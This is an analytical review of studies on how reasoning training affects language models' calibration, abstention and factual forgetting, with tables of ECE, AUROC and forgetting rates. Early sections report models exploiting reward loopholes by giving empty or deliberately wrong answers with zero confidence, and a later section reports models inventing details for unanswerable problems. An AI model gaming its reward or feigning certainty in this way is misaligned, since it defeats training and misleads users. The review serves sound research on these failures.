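Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and they reward both. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.40. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average works out as

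$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Damani and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts, both of which follow from this formula. Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it states the answer's true chance of being correct, $q=p$. That average is then $p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The second part matters because, if the only training signal is a penalty for poor calibration, a model can avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the penalty alone, after it had already been trained for accuracy, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Under the combined reward, a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, less than an honest attempt earns on average.

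The combined reward closes the loophole because the squared penalty never exceeds 1, which is what a correct answer earns. Another standard penalty, the logarithmic one, has no upper limit. It charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so an honest average is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For the answer with a 30% chance, this comes to −0.31. The model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and score 0. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correct answers narrows that range but cannot eliminate it. A bounded penalty avoids this problem only if the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

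Damani and colleagues tested this with a prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Under the squared penalty, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But the logarithmic version did not collapse on a realistic question-answering task, where its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than the squared version's. The risk of collapse is probably greatest where a model is usually unsure, as it would be with long-tail facts.

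### Confidence before and after training

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

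The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
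| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, as the distribution of its stated confidence confirms. Its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore equaled its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA, the training task, and 46% on the other tests. Training raised the ECE on the other tests and lowered it on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more HotpotQA answers right.

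Even before training, the model showed little sense of what it did not know. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance, so by this measure there was little for training to remove. If the model was overconfident throughout, its ECE before training equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 93% on both sets.

The rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 may also depend on how the researchers asked for the confidence. They prompted the pretrained model to write a confidence with its answer, but for the model trained on the ordinary reward, they appended a sentence to its finished answer and had it fill in the number. When they instead prompted this trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tests was 0.39, close to the pretrained model's. They did not give the pretrained model the same prompt, so this comparison isn't fair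 either, but it shows that changing the wording can shift the ECE as much as the training did.

Results from other models are mixed. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran both kinds of training with a partly different set of tests. The next table shows how ordinary reinforcement learning affected performance on tests unlike the training task.

| Study | Model | Trained on | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
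|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
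| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | Mathematics | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the view. Before training, those models could partly distinguish their right answers from wrong ones, and they lost most of that ability. Their accuracy also fell, by about four points for Qwen3-8B and five for Llama-8B, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. But Qwen3-8B must also have become roughly ten points more confident on average while getting more answers wrong.

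Most of these tests are not about rare facts, but for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, Lee and Lee give separate averages for SimpleQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On these, ordinary reinforcement learning left the ECE at 0.56 and lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.50, so this model's stated confidence was useless for factual questions both before and after training.

### Conflicting results on mathematics

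Two 2026 studies trained Qwen3-8B on the same set of mathematics problems with the ordinary reward, then tested it on mathematics. The released Qwen3-8B had already been distilled from a stronger reasoning model, so both studies measure the effect of reinforcement learning on a model already trained to reason.

In Ma and colleagues' results, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy (ECE) shrank, but confidence became less useful for picking out wrong answers (AUROC). Across five tests, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. For the model's stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 and AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532. When they instead calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its response, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 and AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749.

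Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training worsened overconfidence, because their measure of it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure includes only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, so it can't be larger than the ECE, yet they report an ECE of 0.248 for the trained model. Either 0.362 or 0.248 must be wrong, or they calculated the two differently. The fall in AUROC is more reliable evidence for their conclusion.

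In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved both measures over seven mathematics tests, lowering the ECE of stated confidence from 0.472 to 0.199 and raising the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.775. Training only on mathematics also lowered the ECE on code from 0.418 to 0.315, and training only on code lowered it on mathematics from 0.472 to 0.335. A user who kept only the half of the mathematics answers in which the model was most confident would have found 71.2% of them right before training and 92.7% after, although much of that gain comes from the higher accuracy overall.

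It's unclear why two such similar experiments gave conflicting AUROC results. Prompts, training length and the choice of tests could all contribute, and in Fan and colleagues' experiment the AUROC varied by about 0.06 between training runs. Together, the experiments don't support a general claim that RLVR destroys calibration. A more defensible claim is that the ordinary reward does nothing to protect it, so the outcome depends on the rest of the set-up.

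### Confidence on trivia questions

Yao and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence, instead of asking the model for a number.

| Reasoning model | Training | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 → 0.120 |
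| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation alone | 0.110 → 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation alone | 0.112 → 0.127 |

Qwen3-14B fits the fourth view best. Its TriviaQA accuracy hardly changed after distillation (60.6% to 62.3%), but its ECE rose by two thirds, most likely because its answers agreed with each other more often without being right much more often. A reward cannot have caused this, however, because its developers trained it by imitation.

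DeepMath-Zero is a less clear case, because its accuracy fell by 20 points but its ECE rose by only about 0.04. Its ECE would probably have risen far more if its answers had stayed equally consistent, so they must have become less consistent as they became less accurate. Yao and colleagues could therefore still detect its uncertainty by sampling it repeatedly.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the study's accuracy comparisons, because most of the models produced long traces only after training. A trace could make ten sampled answers agree more or less without changing the information the model has about its own reliability.

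### What the calibrated reward restores

In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the reward that includes confidence cut the ECE on other tests to 0.21 and raised the AUROC to 0.68. The AUROC matters more for this view, because a model can lower its ECE just by reporting lower confidence in all its answers.

That is mostly what happened on factual questions in Lee and Lee's rerun. The reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on the three factual tests from 0.56 to 0.23, but the model's AUROC reached only 0.54. The model had learned roughly how often it was wrong, but not which questions it got wrong.

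Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, their reward penalises any difference between the two confidences, and when the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. ECE on all six unfamiliar tests was 0.16 with this reward, compared with 0.20 for Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.50 for the ordinary one. When they shuffled the model's stated confidences at random among its answers, which should destroy any information about individual answers, ECE rose only to 0.19. They take this rise as evidence that the improvement is not just due to lower confidence. That is fair, but nine tenths of the improvement over the ordinary reward remained after the shuffling.

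The extra penalty also changes which stated confidence gets the highest reward. With Lee and Lee's settings, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest reward by stating about 47%. The reward therefore favours slight underconfidence, which helps on unfamiliar tasks where models tend to be overconfident, but the first part of the theorem no longer holds.

The theorem guarantees that the best possible model under Damani and colleagues' reward loses no accuracy, but actual training may not produce that model. In their experiments, accuracy on the training task was less than a point below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Later studies mostly found losses of one to three points on mathematics, although the distilled Llama-8B in Lee and Lee's study lost seven.

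Ma and colleagues attribute this drawback to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. When a model is overconfident but its more confident answers are more often right, an update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while the calibration penalty pushes confidence down. They therefore apply the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. On mathematics, this gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 under Damani and colleagues' reward.

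Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens and use the probability of one relative to the other as the model's confidence, which they can then train directly. They don't have the model write its confidence as a number, because models tend to use only a few numbers and so give many right and wrong answers the same confidence. A model trained this way on code had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, about a third of the ECE with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test the method on factual recall.

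### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models abstain from answering, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions omit necessary information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted the text before the final question in existing problems. A model counts as abstaining if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

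The reasoning models R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their reasoning training, and often invented the missing information. Ordinary Llama models abstained about equally well whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion weights.

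Both reasoning models learned to reason by imitating traces, so no reward taught them to guess, although this result is often read as support for the argument from incentives. The models may have learned to guess by imitating teacher models that learned it through rewards, or they may have seen very few traces that end without a definite answer.

The Tülu 3 models allow a more direct test, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. The first stage after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning. The second trained the models on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely, and the last was RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved over the first two stages, except on questions with missing context, where it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Abstention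 then got worse during RLVR. The 70-billion-weight Tülu models showed consistent results. This pattern matches the argument from incentives, since only the last stage rewarded correctness, but one family of models is a narrow basis for a general rule.

Longer thinking didn't improve abstention either. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, it solved more answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. R1-Distill-Llama-70B behaved similarly, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Each comparison uses the same model weights, so it measures the effect of longer thinking, not of reasoning training.

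The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models and an automatic judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. Random errors of that size would make a real difference look smaller. If one model truly abstained on 60% of questions and another on 45%, and the judge was wrong 12% of the time in each direction, the measured rates would be about 58% and 46%. Errors that affect one kind of model more than the other are a greater concern. The researchers checked the judge on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so it is unclear how well it judges reasoning models' answers.

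*AbstentionBench* also contains few questions of the kind at issue in the fourth view, which are clear and have answers that the model may not know. A model can notice that a problem omits the dog's weight by reading carefully, but it needs some sense of its own memory to notice that it doesn't know where a minor official was born. It could get worse at spotting defective questions and stay as good as before at recognising gaps in its knowledge, or the reverse.

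### Whether the model still registers its uncertainty

A reasoning model that answers when it should decline may have lost the information that its answer is likely to be wrong, or it may still have that information and not act on it. Yao and colleagues argue that some models partly lose it. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state at the end of a question, to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for the model made from MiMo-7B.

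The paper's probe accuracies don't seem to measure how well the probes work. Nine of the ten are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, so the table may list the share of correct answers by mistake. The figures are also implausibly low. The MiMo model got 15.5% of its TriviaQA answers right, so a probe that ignored the model's internal state and always predicted "wrong" would have been correct about 84.5% of the time. The table in the May 2025 version is therefore no evidence that uncertainty disappears from a model's internal state.

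Evidence from unanswerable mathematics problems points the other way. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and three distilled from R1. One problem asks for the value of an expression that uses an undefined operation, ⊗. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, yet they did so for only 17 to 54% of the unanswerable problems. In some failures, the model gave a confident solution based on invented details. In others, it noticed the difficulty but kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, so a low abstention rate doesn't always mean that a model was overconfident.

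Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts where a model had run out of tokens, it said "I don't know" during at least one interruption. They also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal states. For most models, the probes were right more than 80% of the time by the end of the trace, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes may have picked up some superficial oddity of the altered problems, but many models could also explain what was wrong with the problems when asked.

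Kirichenko and colleagues saw something similar in the traces, where reasoning models often expressed uncertainty but then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, and a prompt cannot restore information that training has removed from the weights.

These models still seem to register internally that a problem is unanswerable, but they tend to answer it anyway. Liu and colleagues monitored the models' internal states during reasoning and steered them towards abstaining when those states indicated an unanswerable problem. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. They did not test the models from before reasoning training, so the internal signal could have been stronger then. They also did not test factual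 recall, where the model would have to register a missing memory rather than a missing definition.

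## How much is lost, and which facts

The overwriting view implies that a model loses many facts in reasoning training, while the view that the real loss is in calibration implies that it loses few. The accuracy tables of Yao and colleagues can't show how many facts are lost, because a total score reflects only the net change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts losses and gains separately. It compares nearly 30 models with the versions they started from, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems, which together cover about 100 subdomains.

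### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, then loses 50 of those facts in training and gains 50 others. Its score is 60% both times, although 100 answers have changed. The average doesn't show this change, which matters because someone who asks about one US president isn't helped by a model that only knows about another.

Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question. For question $i$ out of $N$, $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ is 1 if the model was right before training and 0 if it was wrong, and $a_i^{\text{post}}$ records the same thing afterwards. Item-level forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that went from right to wrong. Its mirror image, which they call backward transfer ($BT$), is the share that went from wrong to right:

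$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

In the example both are 5%. Accuracy changes by $BT-F$, so it stays the same whenever the two are equal, however large they are.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B was tested on exam questions about law, history and other liberal arts. Compared with the pretrained Llama, and after a correction for guessing, it went from right to wrong on 9.4% of the questions and from wrong to right on 10.3%. The average score alone would have shown only a gain of about one point.

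### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of this turnover is luck. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, both before and after training, would go from right to wrong on a quarter of them without forgetting anything.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Each lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ gets $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance, which Harmon and colleagues subtract:

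$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The formula for newly right answers subtracts the same amount.

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answers become newly right, raw forgetting is 10%. The model got 20%/3, or 6.7%, of the questions right by luck before training, and it gets 30% wrong afterwards. Subtracting the product of these, 2%, leaves corrected forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this same example in both their first version, from October 2025, and the published version, but their formula gives 8%.

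The correction is probably too small, though. It applies the overall error rate of 30% to the lucky guesses, but the model probably still has to guess on those questions after training, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. At that rate, luck could explain 5 of the 10 points (6.7% times 0.75). This is an upper estimate, because a model often makes the same guess when it is given the same question twice.

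The remaining error seems modest. Reinforcement learning seems to have left INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, almost unchanged, yet it still shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% newly right answers, presumably mostly noise. Harmon and colleagues also repeated the count using only the questions on which a model gave the same result in two separate runs, which excludes most lucky guesses, and the overall pattern held. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little, but a difference of ten is very unlikely to be luck.

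### Results by kind of training

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20% and high if it is above 20%. The names "knowledge" and "culture" are also theirs. The table gives corrected forgetting as a share of all questions in each group.

| Model | Training | All groups (%) | Science (%) | Liberal arts (%) | "Knowledge" (%) | "Culture" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
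| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a pretrained model | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning, from a pretrained model | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning, from a pretrained model | 9.3 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary instruction tuning | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary instruction tuning | 10.8 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 20.6 | 25.3 |
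| s1.1-7B | Small set of reasoning traces | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| s1.1-32B | Small set of reasoning traces | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Large mixed set of traces | 8.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Large set, code only | 17.7 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 21.8 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large set, mathematics only | 28.8 | 24.8 | 32.1 | 33.8 | 49.9 |

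Reasoning training that began from a pretrained model caused little forgetting overall, and newly right answers outnumbered the losses. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost 21.4%. These percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model never knew, so they understate how much of its knowledge was lost. By the same guessing formula, QwQ-32B's starting model knew the answers to 72.3% of the questions, so a loss of 5.4% is about one in 13 of the answers it knew. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost about one in six.

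Models trained on small reasoning datasets forgot little. The two LIMO models, each with 32 billion weights, forgot 2.6% and 3.0%. The 32-billion-weight s1.1 forgot 3.9%, but it was one of two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues found less likely to abstain than the models they were made from. Training can evidently make a model answer when it should decline without making it forget much of what it knew, as the fourth view holds.

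Larger models forgot less. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Small models also guess on more questions, so uncorrected lucky guesses affect their figures more, but that is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Models trained on a single subject lost much more. OpenMath2 lost more than half of what its starting model knew (28.8% out of 54.5%). Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting in the code models as consistently high, although the totals for the two sizes, 17.7% and 14.9%, fall in the range they define as moderate. Models trained on mixed datasets lost less, but those datasets also differed from the narrow ones in size and quality, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale training.

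### What the worst-hit questions ask

Harmon and colleagues report moderate forgetting of general knowledge and high forgetting of culture when reasoning training starts from a pretrained model. The names of these two groups are misleading, so the results are not clear evidence of the scattered loss of facts that the overwriting view predicts. The culture group consists of two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film to go with a list of others. The knowledge group includes two sets of exam questions, on miscellaneous and global facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories.

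Losses in these groups also occur without reasoning training. After ordinary instruction tuning, the same pretrained Llama lost 25.3% of the culture questions, compared with 29.0% after distillation from R1. s1.1 and OpenThinker3, whose reasoning training started from an instruction-tuned model, lost only 2 to 6% of the knowledge questions.

The prompts may explain this. Those for the pretrained models included worked examples before each question, while those for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models contained only instructions. An example helps a good deal with film recommendations, where the right answer depends on what the question-writer had in mind. Instruction tuning and reasoning training may also do the same harm to general knowledge, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

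The science and liberal arts groups are a better guide to factual knowledge, since most of their questions come from exams in subjects such as anatomy, geography and world history. After reasoning training that started from a pretrained model, the 32-billion-weight models lost 2 to 4% of the questions in these groups, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 6 to 9%. So for well-known facts in multiple-choice form, the loss is small in large models and moderate at most in small ones, as long as the training data isn't too narrow.

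### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of the apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the required form. When a question's options were numbers, the code-trained models sometimes replied with the number instead of the letter beside it. In other cases they wrote a short Python program that stored the right answer in a variable and printed it. An automatic scorer that looks for a letter marks all of these answers wrong.

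The prompt affects the measured loss as much as the scorer does. Harmon and colleagues first used an ordinary chat prompt with no examples to test pretrained models specialised in code, and found what looked like heavy forgetting. Most of it disappeared when they added worked examples, so those facts were still in the weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often ignored the instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages, which probably accounts for much of its 21.4%.

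To measure the effect of format failure, Harmon and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-14B, extract the answer from each response. This reduced the outliers, especially Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but left the general pattern unchanged. The losses remained even though the extractor also saw the correct answer and so may have counted some wrong responses as correct. Format failure therefore seems to explain a small part of the forgetting in broadly trained models and a larger part in narrowly trained ones. Harmon and colleagues think it may be the main cause in the code models. They show this comparison in charts but don't give the share of each model's loss due to format alone.

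A format failure has different consequences from a lost fact. Someone who reads the Python program can see the answer, but software that expects a letter can't use it. A developer can fix the format without teaching the model any facts, so the failure should not count as evidence that training overwrote what the model knew.

### Whether rare facts suffer most

These benchmarks barely test rare facts. Their questions cover material that textbooks repeat many times, and the multiple-choice options let a model recognise an answer it could not have recalled. Even the largest models recall rare facts much less reliably than popular ones, so it takes less degradation for a model to lose them.

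One rough test is to compare scores on SimpleQA, where most questions are obscure, with scores on TriviaQA, where most are not. The table shows how much each score changed, relative to its starting value, in Yao and colleagues' eight comparisons of models that had only one kind of reasoning training.

| Starting model | Training | SimpleQA before (%) | Relative change, SimpleQA | Relative change, TriviaQA |
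|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distillation | 21.9 | −23% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 9.7 | −39% | −9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 9.7 | −24% | −2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 7.8 | −33% | +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 7.2 | −46% | −25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.3 | +11% | −37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 5.1 | +2% | −9% |
| MiMo-7B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9 | −63% | −66% |

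In all five comparisons where the model started above 7% on SimpleQA, it lost a larger share of its right answers there than on TriviaQA. The three that started near 5% don't show this pattern, but their scores are too low to be strong evidence. The 11% rise for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to about 26 more right answers out of 4,326 questions. When a model gets only 230 questions right, some by guessing, a few dozen lucky answers can hide a real loss. The small models that Yang and colleagues trained also scored about the same on SimpleQA before and after training, even when reinforcement learning had raised some of their other scores by more than ten points.

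Relative changes also exaggerate the difference between the tests, because the same proportional fall in the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) takes a larger share of a low score than of a high one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the odds fell from 1.72 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and from 0.078 to 0.041 on SimpleQA. They roughly halved on both tests, so this model's results give no reason to think that training affected obscure facts more. In the other four comparisons that started above 7%, the odds fell by a larger proportion on SimpleQA. This is modest evidence that obscure facts are affected more, but it has the usual weakness that most of these models wrote long traces only after training.

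### Rare facts at each stage of training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, provides a better comparison. It gives scores after each stage of later training on tests that include PopQA, with its questions on little-known subjects, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The family includes Think models, which write long reasoning traces, and Instruct models, which don't. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning.

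| Model | PopQA after each stage (%) | MMLU after each stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Think 32B | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 |
| Think 7B | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the PopQA scores of all four models by 1.0 to 6.6 points, while MMLU fell for only one of them, by a single point. When the developers ran the largest Think model's reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps instead of 750, PopQA fell by another point, to 30.9%, and MMLU rose to 86.4%. Repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so these falls are not noise. The models also answered in the same manner before and after reinforcement learning, unlike those in most of Yao and colleagues' comparisons.

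It is less clear that the models lost the facts. Preference training had just raised PopQA scores by about four or five points in every model, and pairs of responses about mathematics, code and general requests are unlikely to have taught them so many birthplaces and film directors. More likely, the training changed how they answered. The scoring seems to count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a longer answer that names several candidates has a better chance of a match. Reinforcement learning may have undone that change. It left the largest Think model only 1.2 points below its score from the first stage, and the smaller one 2.9 points above. MMLU also offers answer options and PopQA does not, so the contrast between them could reflect the difference between recognising and recalling an answer rather than between common and rare facts.

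Rare details may also go first because of how models are trained on human feedback. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), this training relies on a reward model that has learned mostly from common material, which pushes the model being trained towards generic answers without rare details. A program that checks algebra has no such bias, but Olmo's reinforcement learning also included general chat judged by another model, so the explanation could apply there.

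### Facts sorted by popularity

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, sorted individual facts by popularity, which neither of these comparisons does, but they studied ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, in which GO:0005739 stands for mitochondrion. The model already knew 43 codes, 22 in the training set and 21 outside it. It got 24 of them wrong at some point during 20 passes through the data. Codes in the training set went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of the others.

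None of their measures of popularity predicted the losses to a statistically significant degree, but 43 codes are enough to detect only the strongest effects. Their best estimate is that a code one standard deviation more frequent than another in biomedical articles (on a logarithmic scale) went wrong at a third of the other's rate. The margin of error runs from a tenth of the other's rate to slightly above it, so popular facts may be strongly protected or not protected at all. They also counted a code as lost after a single wrong answer, even if the model later got it right again.

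No study seems to have sorted facts by popularity and tested each one before and after reasoning training. Such a study could use existing materials, since PopQA records the page views of every subject and Olmo's developers release their models after each training stage. The available evidence tends to suggest heavier losses among rare facts, but it comes from whole-test scores, which can't show whether the same model lost a novelist's birthplace and kept the capital of Australia.

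Such a study would have to account for lucky guesses more carefully than a test of popular facts does. Suppose a model knows 10 of 100 rare facts and guesses 5 more correctly, while it knows 80 of 100 popular facts and guesses 2 more correctly. If training doesn't change what the model knows, but all the lucky guesses fail the second time, the model will seem to have forgotten a third of the rare facts it first got right (5 of 15) and only 2% of the popular ones (2 of 82). To avoid this, researchers would need to ask each question several times before training and track only the facts the model reliably gets right.

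## Whether imitation or reinforcement learning does the damage

Several studies have found that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate examples. The studies attribute the difference to the fact that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own outputs. Yet two of the models that Yao and colleagues tested lost 20 and 30 points on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone.

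### Equal gains at unequal cost

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. Imitation and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. For mathematics, the model imitated DeepSeek-R1 traces that ended in the right answer, which is ordinary distillation. The reinforcement learning used the usual right-or-wrong reward, with no KL penalty.

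A run that learns more also tends to forget more, so comparing single runs would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six older tests. At equal gains on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the older tests. SFT on the chemistry questions still weakened old abilities as it added new ones in larger models, with 7 or 14 billion weights.

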